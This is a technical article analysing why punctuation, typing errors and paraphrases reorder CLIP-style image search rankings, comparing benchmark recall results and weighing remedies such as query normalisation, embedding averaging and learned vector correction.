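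A shift δ of the query embedding can change the difference between two images' scores by at most the length of δ times the distance between the image embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found an average cosine of 0.47 between CLIP's embeddings of COCO images, which puts two typical images about 1.03 apart. A shift of length 0.1 can therefore change the difference between their scores by at most 0.10. A shift of that length in a random direction in 512 dimensions would typically change it by about 0.005, which equals the gap between the scores of the first and third images in the umbrella example.

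Near-duplicates, by contrast, tend to rise or fall together. Two video frames with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart, so the same shift can change the difference between their scores by at most 0.014. An edit may therefore push a whole group of similar frames out of the top ten.

For a cosine distance d between the original and changed query embeddings, the shift has length $\sqrt{2d}$, which is also the most that any one image's score can change. Even a cosine distance of 0.005 gives a shift of length 0.1, a tenth of the embedding's length. Liang and colleagues omit the square root from this relation, so the quantity they call the Euclidean distance is its square.

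### How crowded is the top of a ranking?

Suppose the scores of a million images follow a normal distribution. The average gap between the first and second scores is then about 0.2 standard deviations, between the tenth and eleventh about 0.022, and between the 100th and 101st about 0.0025. A small shift of the query embedding can therefore reorder the images around rank 10 much more easily than it can displace the first image.

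Small shifts reorder images more easily in a larger collection, but the effect grows slowly with size because few of the added images score near the top. The gap between the 10th and 11th highest scores is about 0.038 standard deviations in a collection of 1,000 images and 0.019 in one of 100 million.

### A baseline for an unremarkable encoder

To see how much reordering to expect, it helps to split the edited query into a part along the original and a part at right angles to it. If θ is the angle between the two embeddings and u is a vector of length one perpendicular to y, then

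$$y'=y\cos\theta+u\sin\theta,\qquad x_i\cdot y'=(x_i\cdot y)\cos\theta+(x_i\cdot u)\sin\theta$$

The first term keeps the old order. All the reordering comes from the second, the images' scores along u.

The baseline assumes that the scores along y and along u are normally distributed across the collection, vary equally, and are uncorrelated. The correlation between the old and new scores is then cos θ, which is one minus the cosine distance. Let α be the share of images in the top k, here 10 in a million, and z the cut-off above which a standard normal variable falls with probability α, here 4.265. The expected share of the top k that the edit replaces is

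$$\ell(\theta)=\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{2\pi\alpha}\int_0^\theta e^{-\frac{z^2}{2}\tan^2(s/2)}\,ds\;\approx\;1.79\,\theta$$

The approximation on the right holds for small angles. The table shows the results of this calculation, which illustrates the effect but does not describe any particular CLIP model.

| Cosine distance | Length of shift | Expected overlap@10 | Pairs of images still in the same order |
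|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.92 | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.75 | 95.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.316 | 0.47 | 89.9% |

(The formula uses a fixed cut-off that ten images pass on average. Taking exactly ten images each time would lower the overlaps by one or two percentage points.)

The last column comes from a formula in *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012), which studies how noise in scores changes a ranking. The formula reduces to 1 − θ/π in this baseline. At a distance of 0.05, nine out of ten pairs in the collection keep their order, but more than half of the top ten is new. Zuk and colleagues also found that the top of a list is much more sensitive to noise than the ranking as a whole. When they applied their method to lists of genes that predict how cancer patients will fare, it took data from about 1,000 patients for the expected overlap with the true list to reach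 0.5, so the problem also occurs outside images and neural networks.

The noise is independent for each item, whereas a query edit changes the scores of similar images in similar ways. This correlation hardly affects the average overlap in the baseline, but it should make the overlap vary more between queries.

The baseline also reproduces Tran and Rossetto's observation that overlap rises with the length of the list. At a distance of 0.01, it predicts an overlap of 0.75 for the first 10 images and 0.81 for the first 1,000.

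Real scores may not be normally distributed. If a query has twelve clearly correct images that score well above everything else, an edit can reorder those twelve but will rarely move other images above them. If a query has no clearly correct images, its top ten come from many weak matches with similar scores, and the normal baseline is probably more accurate.

In the baseline, the distance between query embeddings has to be around 0.00001 to keep 99% of the top ten on average, a change small enough for a user to ignore. To achieve this, an encoder would have to produce almost the same embedding for a query with and without a full stop.

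### Why the smallest edits look most brittle

Dividing by cosine distance, as the brittleness index does, gives the smallest edits the highest values even if an encoder treats all edits alike. The baseline shows how large this effect is:

| Cosine distance | Lost overlap@10 | Lost overlap ÷ cosine distance | Lost overlap ÷ length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 80 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 | 1.8 |
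| 0.05 | 0.53 | 11 | 1.7 |

In the third column, the smallest edit looks more than seven times as brittle as the largest, although the same rule produced all three rows. The pattern is the same with instability, which the index uses and which would be about 0.07, 0.23 and 0.49 at p = 0.99. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between CLIP's embeddings of COCO captions, so the average distance between different texts is about 0.49. With that value, the brittleness index falls from 3.6 to 2.4 to 1.6.

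Tran and Rossetto report this order, so their result doesn't require the models to be especially sensitive to punctuation. It would be better to divide by the length of the shift, as in the last column. The baseline is then nearly flat, so a high value for full stops would be evidence of such sensitivity.

This objection does not apply to comparisons between models at the same distance. The baseline predicts the same instability at a given distance for every encoder that fits its assumptions, so the different slopes that Tran and Rossetto found reflect differences between the models' embedding spaces.

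The baseline also suggests that when a full stop changes the ranking, the main problem may be that the text encoder moves the query embedding at all, rather than that the ranking changes too much in response.

Comparison with the simple model could also show whether the encoders react too strongly overall. An instability of 0.568, the baseline in Tran and Rossetto's regression, corresponds to a cosine distance of about 0.07 in the simple model, if their figure is an average and uses the standard definition of RBO. If their edits typically moved the queries much less than that, the encoders would be more fragile than the simple model, but their text doesn't give the distances.

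### Does the modality gap make rankings fragile?

Tran and Rossetto suggest that the shape of CLIP's embedding space "may heighten sensitivity" to small edits. One feature they mention is the modality gap, the separation of image and text embeddings into two regions. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the regions' centres on 5,000 COCO images and captions. The gap is well established, but its effect on query edits is a conjecture, and for image search the algebra is mostly evidence against such an effect.

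Write each image embedding as the average image embedding m plus a remainder $r_i$. The score of image i is then

$$x_i\cdot y=m\cdot y+r_i\cdot y$$

The first term is the same for every image. An edit changes it for every image by the same amount, so it can't cause a swap. Moving all the image embeddings closer to the texts by adding one fixed vector would leave the ranking exactly as it was, for the original query and for the edited one. Their overlap would stay the same too. (This assumes that nobody rescales the images to length one afterwards, which changes the scores unevenly.)

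A theorem in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, but it concerns noise in the items being retrieved, not in the query. Under that noise, closing the gap makes the nearest match less likely to change, provided that the gap is at right angles to the directions in which the embeddings vary. Rewording changes the retrieved items in classification, where an image is the query and the class names are the candidates. For example, CLIP recognised a dog in one photograph with the wording "a photo of a dog" but chose "frog" when both names came after "photograph of the".

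The difference matters because random noise in a candidate's embedding is multiplied by the whole query vector, including the part that points along the gap, so a shorter gap makes the product smaller. In text-to-image search with an edited query, the images stay fixed and the gap doesn't affect the comparison.

Chowers and colleagues also tested rewording on multiple-choice questions about images. As they closed the gap, accuracy with reworded answers rose, while accuracy with the original answers didn't change. Again, the texts were the candidates. They also replaced the wrong answers with different ones drawn from the whole dataset, so only the correct answers were reworded in the ordinary sense. The theorem doesn't cover this case, as they acknowledge, because rewording moved the texts almost entirely within the region they already occupied and hardly at all along the gap.

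That last measurement is the most useful one for query edits because it is direct evidence of which way a rewording moves the embedding. The direction differs from the one we would expect from the modality-gap explanation.

Narrowing the modality gap does not reliably improve accuracy. Liang and colleagues found mixed results, although Tran and Rossetto cite them for "consistent performance improvements" from reducing it. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.8% with a larger gap. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it rose from 54.1% to 56.5% with a smaller one. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes in its review of later work that narrowing the gap after training may even make a model worse.

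Researchers also disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to the random starting weights, which place the two encoders' outputs in separate narrow cones, and to a training loss that preserves the separation. A model they trained from a starting gap of only 0.04 ended with a gap of 0.75, compared with 1.30 for a model with an ordinary start. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) still found a gap after training in an idealised simulation without the proposed causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. The cause matters for designing new models, but under either explanation the gap adds the same amount to every image's score.

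### Off-centre and uneven embeddings

A second geometric explanation is more promising. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) examined the embeddings that CLIP's ViT-B/32 model produces for COCO images and captions, before they are scaled to length one. The image embeddings and the caption embeddings each lie in a thin ellipsoidal shell centred well away from the origin. The embeddings vary much more in some dimensions than in others, and the dimensions are correlated.

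The shell's thinness is unlikely to matter. Random vectors with many dimensions usually have similar lengths, and image search scales every vector to length one anyway.

The position of the embeddings' centre could matter. The centre of the text embeddings was 1.03 times as far from the origin as the typical spread around it, and for images the ratio was 0.94. These ratios imply an average cosine of about 0.51 between texts and 0.47 between images, the same values that Liang and colleagues measured. About half of the squared length of a text embedding therefore comes from a component that all texts share.

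Suppose this common part gives every image about the same score. It then contributes nothing to the ranking, but it does make all text embeddings look more alike. Only the other half separates one query from another, so the correlation between the old and new scores is not 1 − d but

$$1-\frac{d}{0.49}$$

An edit at distance 0.01 would have the effect of one at about 0.02, and the expected overlap@10 would fall from 0.75 to 0.65. In this sense an off-centre space can heighten sensitivity. The brittleness index already corrects for it, however, because its scaling factor is the average distance between different queries, which is the same 0.49. Differences in the index between models should therefore have some other cause. (Images do differ somewhat in how close they lie to the common direction, so the correction is only approximate.)

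Uneven variation is harder to dismiss. The baseline assumes that image scores vary as much along the direction of the edit as along the query. Let λ be the ratio of the two standard deviations. The baseline has λ = 1, and in general an edit by the angle θ has the effect of an edit by

$$\theta_{\text{eff}}=\arctan(\lambda\tan\theta)$$

At a cosine distance of 0.01, the expected overlap@10 is 0.87 for λ = 0.5, 0.75 for λ = 1 and 0.53 for λ = 2. Two edits can therefore move a query equally far but change the results by very different amounts. This could explain why the slopes differ between models, and it could mean that full stops change the results either less or more than paraphrases at the same distance.

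It is unknown which of these happens. Levi and Gilboa measured the shape of the space without editing any queries. Tran and Rossetto did edit queries, but they didn't report in which directions the embeddings moved. They remark that decision boundaries are "so thin" that minimal edits can cross them, but this doesn't settle the question. A ranking of a million images has about 500 billion boundaries, one for each pair, and the amount of reordering depends on how many of them lie close to the query in the direction of the edit.

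### Can distances between texts be trusted?

All these calculations use the cosine distance between two texts, which CLIP's loss never uses directly. Dividing by that distance would be pointless if it were arbitrary.

Herzog and Wang argue that distances between inputs of the same kind, such as two images, are more reliable than earlier work suggested. They support this with the algebraic argument about anchors and with experiments on images. Earlier work took CLIP's mediocre results at using a photograph of a cat or dog to find others of the same animal as a sign that its image-to-image distances are unreliable. CLIP scored 87.1 on this test, but DINOv2, which is trained only on images, scored 81.8, so training on image–text pairs can't be the reason for the weak result. Herzog and Wang also compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2, whose training also compares images with images, and found almost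 identical distributions of distances.

They don't claim to have disproved the hypothesis by experiment, and they didn't test distances between texts. Findings about images may not apply to captions, because two wordings of a query may differ only in a full stop, while two photographs of a cat differ in many details. Experiments on images alone don't show whether a text encoder places two such similar wordings sensibly.

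The algebraic argument is also weaker in practice because image embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. A text's cosines with enough images determine its embedding only if those cosines are exact. When a text moves a long way in a direction along which images hardly vary, its cosines with different images change by nearly equal amounts, so training does little to fix its position along that direction. The cosine distance between two wordings may therefore include a good deal of movement that has little or no effect on rankings.

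Measuring the shift by its effect on image scores avoids the dispute. For each edit, one could divide the standard deviation of the score changes $x_i\cdot\delta$ across the collection by that of the original scores. This ratio ignores movement that changes all scores equally, including any along the modality gap, and it grows in proportion to the size of the shift rather than to its square. An experiment like Tran and Rossetto's already produces all the embeddings needed to compute it.

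## Does an unstable ranking mean worse search results?

An unstable ranking is not always worse. An edit can replace the whole first page with equally good images. It can also push out the only image the user wanted while leaving nearly everything else in place. On average, though, small edits make image search less accurate. Typing errors usually reduce accuracy more than rewording does, even though rewording changes the ranking more.

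### Replaced images and lost images

Suppose a video collection contains twenty nearly identical frames of a woman with a red umbrella in the rain. The umbrella query returns ten of them, and the same query with a full stop added returns the other ten. Overlap@10 is 0, but both lists are equally useful to someone looking for such a scene.

Suppose someone wants one particular photograph, and it ranks tenth for their query. Adding a full stop to the query moves it to eleventh, and another image takes its place. Overlap@10 is 0.9, but the photograph is no longer on the first page of ten results.

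Overlap does limit how much the quality can change. Let $P_A(k)$ and $P_B(k)$ be the shares of correct images among the first k for two wordings with the same meaning. The images in both lists count equally towards both shares, so only the replaced images can make a difference:

$$|P_A(k)-P_B(k)|\le 1-\text{overlap@}k$$

If an edit to the query replaces two of the first ten images, the number of correct images among the ten can rise or fall by at most two. This number therefore cannot change much when the top ten before and after the edit overlap heavily, but when they overlap little, the results may be better, worse or equally good.

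Benchmarks built from captioned photographs usually accept only one correct image per query. Let ℓ be the share of queries for which an edit pushes this image out of the top k, and g the share for which it brings the image in. Recall@k then changes by

$$\text{recall}_{\text{edited}}-\text{recall}_{\text{original}}=g-\ell$$

If small changes to the queries push the correct image out of the top results for 20% of them and bring it in for another 15%, recall falls by only 5 percentage points, even though the outcome changes for 35% of the queries. A small drop in recall is therefore weak evidence that the rankings were stable.

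### Recall after typing errors, synonyms and shuffling

Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval*, tested four CLIP-style models with 13 edits to the queries. The queries were captions from COCO and Flickr30k, and more detailed versions of them. The table shows results for the ordinary Flickr30k captions. The first row is the sum of recall@1, recall@5 and recall@10 in percent, so the maximum is 300. The other rows give the relative change in this sum.

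| Edit | ALIGN | AltCLIP | CLIP | GroupViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 162.0 | 155.2 | 108.3 | 53.6 |
| irrelevant statement added | −3.6% | +1.2% | −2.3% | −0.3% |
| words replaced by synonyms or variants | −2.6% | −4.2% | −6.5% | −7.2% |
| typing errors | −5.6% | −9.0% | −18.7% | −11.2% |
| all words shuffled | −25.7% | −21.6% | −36.1% | −10.8% |

Typing errors lowered every model's performance more than synonyms did. For three of the four models, adding an irrelevant statement had a smaller effect than synonyms, although Hendriksen and colleagues write that synonyms and similar variations had the smallest effect of all.

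The large loss they report from shuffling agrees fairly well with earlier results, though they present it as contradicting them. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' test, shuffling also lowered CLIP's recall@1 on Flickr30k by more than a quarter.

An edit can also improve the results, and a measure of instability doesn't distinguish better results from worse ones. In one example, misspelling "couple" as "coupel" in "a red rose is sitting next to a couple of mugs" improved the result, perhaps because "couple" also suggests two people. In another caption, misspelling "motorcycles" as "omtorcycles" made the result worse.

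Some of the study's figures should be treated with caution. CLIP's recall@1 on unedited Flickr30k captions is 19.3%, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured 59.1% on the 1,000 test images. A larger pool of images or a processing error could explain the gap, though the study reportedly used the standard split. On COCO, shuffling words within groups of three lowered CLIP's sum to 26, while shuffling all the words lowered it only to 41. The milder edit should do less harm, as it did for the other three models. The study's largest gain, 10% for CLIP when synonyms replaced words in detailed Flickr30k captions, also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

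More detailed captions may reduce the harm from small edits. Typing errors lowered ALIGN's performance by 11.2% with ordinary COCO captions and 8.5% with detailed ones, as one would expect if a single word matters less in a longer query. On Flickr30k, however, the losses were smaller with detailed captions for only 5 of the 13 edits.

### Why rewording changes more but costs less

An older and broader study found the same order. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, applied 16 kinds of text edit to captions from Flickr30k and COCO. They added up recall for searches in both directions, from text to image and from image to text, for a maximum of 600. Across all edits, the sum for CLIP without extra training fell by 7.8% on Flickr30k and by 13.4% on COCO. The losses on Flickr30k varied widely:

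| Edit | Change in CLIP's recall sum |
|---|---|
| neighbouring key | −19.1% |
| character replaced | −18.5% |
| scanning error, such as "app1es" | −10.4% |
| synonym | −6.9% |
| words swapped | −5.7% |
| words deleted | −3.7% |
| punctuation inserted | −2.7% |
| translated into another language and back | −1.8% |
| more formal style | −0.4% |

Tran and Rossetto found nearly the opposite order when they measured instability, but the findings are compatible. A misspelling can remove the encoder's information about an object in the picture, so the correct image loses its advantage over the others. A good paraphrase preserves that information. It may reorder all the other images, but this doesn't affect recall as long as the one correct image stays near the top.

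The type of collection probably matters too. A caption often has only one good match among Flickr30k's 1,000 test images, but a million video frames can contain many near matches. COCO's usual test set has five times as many images as Flickr30k's, and CLIP lost more there, though the captions also differ. Recall on a small benchmark may therefore understate how much an edit harms search in a large collection.

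Differences in the edits also explain part of the contrast. Qiu and colleagues applied character and word edits at five levels of severity and averaged the results. Their example of a keyboard error misspells two of eight words, which is more than most short queries would have. Tran and Rossetto's lexical class, however, includes changes of case, which have no effect on most of their models.

Qiu and colleagues tried to preserve each caption's meaning by using a separate language model to compare the original and edited versions. If the similarity was too low, they edited the caption again, up to 100 times, before discarding it. Their own examples show that the meaning could still change, although they say the check guarantees that it stays close. One edit turns "an orange metal bowl strainer" into "an old orange metal bowl strainer", which adds a detail that may be false. Another changes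 "bowl" to "towl" and "filled" to "fillet". Some of the lost recall may therefore come from captions that no longer describe the picture accurately.

*Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in video search. The study tested five models, none of which used CLIP's encoders, with up to 35 text edits. On MSR-VTT, a set of short captioned clips, character changes reduced the models' recall by 19% to 29% on average. Changes of style, such as putting a sentence in the passive, reduced recall by at most 10% and sometimes slightly improved it. On a set of cooking videos, adding adverbs or irrelevant phrases raised one model's recall by 14%.

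### Searches that combine a photo with a question

*SnapBench*, by Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), covers newer models, including SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding. It simulates a person who takes a photo with a phone and asks a short question, such as "What kind of fish is this?". The system then searches 9,085 items, each consisting of an image and a machine-written caption. The benchmark has 1,145 queries and eight ways of corrupting the question, each of which changes the word that names the object.

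None of the benchmark's five search modes is ordinary text-to-image search. The two closest use only the question as the query; one searches captions, and the other searches images with captions. The table shows the percentage of queries whose top result was correct in the caption search, for five of the 16 models.

| Model | Original question | Character errors | Word repeated or moved | Whole-sentence edits |
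|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.6 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| BLIP | 21.8 | 9.7 | 21.4 | 8.5 |
| E5-V | 22.1 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 23.2 | 15.2 | 22.8 | 8.3 |

The scores are low even without errors because the question alone doesn't identify the fish in the photo. Typing errors have an unusually large effect for the same reason. "Fish" is the only informative word, so misspelling it as "gish" leaves the encoder with little useful information. CLIP lost 62% of its score under character errors, and when it searched images and captions together, its score fell from 19.0% to 7.6%.

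The last column mixes two kinds of edit. One adds small talk, such as a remark about traffic. The other reduces the question to "What is this?", which removes the word "fish", so worse results for that edit are appropriate and don't indicate a lack of robustness.

Text errors hardly mattered when the query combined a photo with a question. The average score across the 16 models was 63.2% for clean questions and 63.5% for questions with character errors. Chen and colleagues explain that the question contributed little and often made results worse. CLIP put a correct item first for 70.3% of the queries when it used only the photo to search images and captions, but for just 49.5% when it also used the question. A question about fish raises the scores of all the fish in the collection, which can push the right one down the ranking. Damaging the question can even improve results, as it did for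 Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, whose score rose from 64.6% to 71.0% under the whole-sentence edits.

Stability is therefore not a reliable sign of quality, because a system can be insensitive to errors in a text simply because the text is of little use to it. The same problem affects another of the study's findings, a correlation of only 0.04 across models between the number of tokens an edit changed and the resulting loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured this with the photo in the query, so it doesn't show that broken-up words are harmless in a text-only search.

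Missing labels are another difficulty. Chen and colleagues argue that a good item without a label for a query lowers the clean and corrupted scores equally, so it can't affect the difference between them. This is true only if the item affects both rankings in the same way, which it doesn't if it comes first only after the edit. The problem grows with the number of results an edit replaces. Penha and colleagues checked for it in text search.

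### Why report robustness next to accuracy?

A standard benchmark score depends on one wording of each query. COCO and Flickr30k have five captions per image, but recall treats each one as a separate query, so it doesn't measure whether a model finds the same image with all five. The captions also lack the mistakes real users make. In a sample of 5,000 real photo-and-question searches, Chen and colleagues' automatic checks flagged 47% of the questions for unknown words, too little content or no word naming an object. Not all of these are typing errors, but carefully written captions are clearly not typical of what people enter.

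Accuracy on clean queries also doesn't show how well a model handles errors. BLIP and E5-V score almost the same on SnapBench's original questions when searching captions, but with character errors E5-V scores 16.4% and BLIP 9.7%. Errors can reverse the order of two models. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on Flickr30k, TCL without extra training beat a fine-tuned CLIP by 563.8 to 544.3 on the original captions but lost by 501.9 to 512.0 on the edited ones.

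Wording can affect a published accuracy figure in classification as well. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that changing the label "a photo of [class]" to "a photo of a [class]" raised CLIP's accuracy by more than five percentage points on Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects. A single function word can therefore matter as much as the difference between two published models. The edit affects the comparison differently than in image search, because the labels in classification are the candidates being ranked, not the query.

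Repeatability also matters in itself, both to people who want to find a picture again and to auditors who count which people a search engine shows. In Schlegel and colleagues' test, changing "image" to "picture" replaced about 11 of the first 100 images. By the inequality above, this could change any group's share of those images by up to about 11 percentage points on average. An auditor who tried only one wording could mistake such a change for a difference between two search engines.

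The argument is weaker for content filters, because the developer normally writes the filter's labels once and users' typing errors don't affect them. But if the developer revises a label or moves to software that treats punctuation differently, some images may cross the threshold even though the policy hasn't changed.

### When stability is worthless or unwanted

A search engine that ignored the query would have perfectly stable rankings, and real models can come close to this. GroupViT's recall fell the least when Hendriksen and colleagues shuffled the words of Flickr30k captions, but its recall sum with intact captions (53.6) was still lower than CLIP's with shuffled ones (69.2).

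A robustness score can hide the same weakness. Schiappa and colleagues define absolute robustness as one minus the drop in recall, with recall written as a fraction. One of their models had a recall@5 of only 7.5% on the cooking videos, so it would have scored 0.925 even if an edit had removed every correct result. Their relative version divides the drop by the original recall before subtracting it from one, and would correctly give 0. But a relative score of 0.9 could mean that recall fell from 80% to 72% or from 10% to 9%.

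Users may also want the results to change. People who reword a query have often just seen bad results, and a perfectly stable engine would show them the same ones again. This is a good argument against requiring identical rankings for every paraphrase, particularly when the new wording adds information. For example, Hendriksen and colleagues' more detailed captions raised CLIP's recall@1 on Flickr30k from 19.3% to 24.9%. The argument hardly applies to adding a full stop, because people don't do that to get different images.

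Much of the remaining variation is harmless, as with the twenty frames of the same umbrella. If developers count all of it as a fault, they could end up working on the order of near-duplicates while users still fail to find what they want.

### What a joint report should contain

Recall and overlap answer different questions, and a report needs both, together with the shares of queries that gain and lose a correct result. In this invented example, a typing error lowers recall@10 equally for two models:

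| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@10, original queries | 60% | 60% |
| Recall@10, misspelled queries | 55% | 55% |
| Queries that lose the correct image | 6% | 20% |
| Queries that gain it | 1% | 15% |
| Queries that succeed with both wordings | 54% | 40% |
| Overlap@10 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A user of model Q who makes a typing error is over three times as likely to miss an image that the correct spelling would have found. A report that gives only recall would not show this difference, because recall is the same for both models.

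The main objections to measuring stability don't apply to the share of queries that succeed with every wording. An engine that always returns the same images would score close to zero, because those images are wrong for most queries. Swapping one correct image for another doesn't lower the score if both are labeled as correct. However, adding wordings to a test can lower the share but never raise it, so two models should be compared on exactly the same set of wordings.

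Gains and losses also determine how precise a comparison is. For n independent queries, the standard error of the change in recall is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{g+\ell-(g-\ell)^2}{n}}$$

With 1,000 queries, this is 0.8 percentage points for model P and 1.9 for model Q. A change of 2 points would be fairly clear evidence for P but could easily be chance for Q. COCO and Flickr30k have several captions per image, which are not independent queries, so the true uncertainty on those datasets is larger.

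A study should report results separately for each kind of edit, and people should check that the synonyms and paraphrases preserve the query's meaning. The study should also report the size of the image collection, the number of correct images per query, and the software settings for capitals and punctuation. If an edit brings unlabeled images into the results, someone should judge at least a sample of them for relevance.

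## What makes the encoders more stable, and at what cost?

Cleaning up the query before it reaches the encoder is the easiest remedy. It can completely remove the effects of capitals, punctuation and spacing, but it doesn't help with paraphrases. Training the text encoder on typing errors or paraphrases makes rankings more stable, though not fully stable, and often reduces accuracy on ordinary queries.

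The table lists the remedies roughly in order of increasing effort. The third column matters to anyone who already runs a search engine, because new image vectors require reprocessing the whole collection.

| Remedy | What changes | Stored image vectors | Edits in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up the query | the text, before the tokeniser | remain usable | none needed for capitals and punctuation |
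| Merging several wordings | the number of texts per search | remain usable | templates and machine-written descriptions |
| Correcting the query's vector | a small network after the text encoder | remain usable | deleted words, and a mixture of 16 kinds of edit |
| Training on paraphrases | the text encoder | remain usable | paraphrases |
| Training on harmful typing errors | the text encoder | remain usable | changed characters |
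| Using a language model as the text encoder | both encoders | need recomputing | all three classes |

### Cleaning up the query

Lowercasing every query and deleting any final full stop reduces the instability from changes in capitalisation or a final full stop to zero, whatever the model. Queries that are identical before tokenisation get the same tokens, embedding and ranking. This preprocessing needs no training and takes almost no time, and many tokenisers already lowercase text.

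Lowercasing a query or changing its punctuation can remove meaning. Lowercasing turns "Polish shoes", meaning shoes from Poland, into "polish shoes", which describes someone polishing shoes. A program that replaces every hyphen with a space turns "man-eating shark" into "man eating shark", which could describe a man eating shark meat. Deleting only the final full stop avoids the hyphen problem and still covers the most common case.

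A cleaned query may also look less like the captions the model was trained on. A model that keeps capitals was probably trained on "Paris" far more often than "paris", so lowercasing could make its results stable but worse. For SigLIP 2, whose training text was all in lower case, lowercasing brings the query closer to the training data. A developer can test both forms on a set of labelled queries and keep the one with the higher recall.

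A spelling corrector extends the idea to typing errors, but imperfectly. It can turn "umbrells" back into "umbrella", but it will usually leave "fog" unchanged when the user meant "dog", because "fog" is also a word. It may also wrongly change the name of a brand or a breed. *Robustness in Both Domains* notes, citing earlier work by its first author, that deliberate attacks can easily defeat spelling correctors. This matters little for a search engine whose users only make accidental typos.

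A search engine could go further and reduce every query to its keywords, so that a full sentence and its keyword version always produce the same ranking. But this would discard information the user typed. For example, "a dog in a car" and "a dog on a car" would both become "dog car".

### Merging several wordings

Radford and colleagues already combined different wordings in 2021, but to classify images rather than search for them. They put each class name into 80 templates, such as "a photo of a big dog" and "a photo of a small dog", and averaged the text embeddings. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, this raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single template. The class names stay the same, so a program has to compute the averages only once, whereas a search engine would have to encode every variant of each new query.

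Averaging should also make rankings more stable. Suppose the embedding of each wording is a common vector for the meaning plus an independent deviation. Averaging m wordings then divides the expected squared length of the deviation by m. If two users' queries are each averaged over m wordings, the cosine distance between them falls by about the same factor. In the simple model with a million images, averaging five wordings could reduce a distance of 0.05 to 0.01 and raise the expected overlap@10 from 0.47 to 0.75.

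Schlegel and colleagues' results fit this assumption fairly well, since two free paraphrases of a caption overlapped with each other about as much as with the original. If the paraphrases had varied independently around the original, they should have overlapped less with each other than with it. But a program that writes variants of a user's sentence will tend to keep some of its word choices. Averaging doesn't remove a deviation that all the variants share, so the gain in practice is probably smaller than fivefold.

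Averaging completely removes the effect of edits from a small, closed set. If the engine always averages the embeddings of the query with and without a full stop, it gets the same vector whichever form the user typed. This requires a second pass through the text encoder, but there is no need to decide which form is better.

Mahadev and colleagues study searches that combine a photo with an instruction. GPT-5 writes a short, a medium and a long description of the image the user wants, and they describe two ways to merge these texts. One method averages the three text embeddings and searches once. The other searches with each description separately and combines the results by similarity score.

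The two methods are closer than they seem. For an image with embedding x and m texts with embeddings $y_1,\dots,y_m$,

$$x\cdot\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}y_j\right)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x\cdot y_j$$

so averaging the vectors gives the same ranking as averaging every image's scores afterwards. They can differ only if the second method uses something other than the average, such as the highest score, or if each search returns just its top results. Suppose image P scores 0.31 with all three texts, while image Q scores 0.35, 0.28 and 0.28. P comes first by average and Q by highest score. For stability the average seems the better choice, because the highest score lets one odd wording decide.

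The extra time per query depends on where the variants come from. Templates and punctuation variants add almost none. Generating text takes one to two seconds per query in Mahadev and colleagues' setup, compared with 0.02 to 0.15 seconds for the methods that only compute embeddings. Their three descriptions also differ in length and detail, so the setup does not test merging the paraphrases that different users might type.

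A second model can also reorder the first results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes text and images together, receives the photo, the instruction and one candidate image, and answers whether the candidate is relevant. The candidates are then sorted by the probability of "yes". This improved accuracy for all the search methods, but it takes about 0.12 seconds per candidate on one GPU, or 12 seconds for 100 candidates checked one after another.

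Such a check might also make the order of the candidates more stable, since the order would no longer depend on CLIP's tiny score differences. But the check can't add an image that wasn't among the candidates, and rewording the instruction might also change the second model's answers.

### Correcting the query's vector

A developer can also adjust the query's embedding after the text encoder produces it, leaving both encoders unchanged. In *SPARC*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small two-layer network to do this for queries with missing words. For the smallest CLIP model they used, the network has about 0.5 million parameters, compared with 151 million in the two encoders combined.

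For a query embedding z of length one, the network h proposes a change. SPARC keeps only the part of it at right angles to z, adds that part to z and scales the result back to length one:

$$g(z)=\frac{z+r}{\lVert z+r\rVert},\qquad r=h(z)-\big(h(z)\cdot z\big)\,z$$

The final query mixes 40% of the original vector with 60% of the corrected one and is again scaled to length one. The length of r controls how far the correction turns the vector.

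During training, a program deletes 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in a caption. One part of the loss pulls the corrected vector of the shortened caption towards the original encoder's vector for the complete caption. Another part rewards matching the right image, and a third penalises a correction that shrinks the right image's lead over the best wrong one. The network also gets a small penalty for changing the vectors of complete captions.

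Mao and colleagues tested the resulting model on queries with words deleted and on the text edits from Qiu and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives recall@1 in percent for text-to-image search with CLIP ViT-B/32. "Fine-tuned CLIP" is CLIP with all its parameters retrained on the same data.

| Test set | Queries | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | intact | 58.9 | 62.5 | 67.4 |
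| Flickr30k | edited, average | 40.7 | 45.4 | 50.3 |
| COCO | intact | 30.5 | 34.6 | 38.8 |
| COCO | edited, average | 20.2 | 24.3 | 28.4 |

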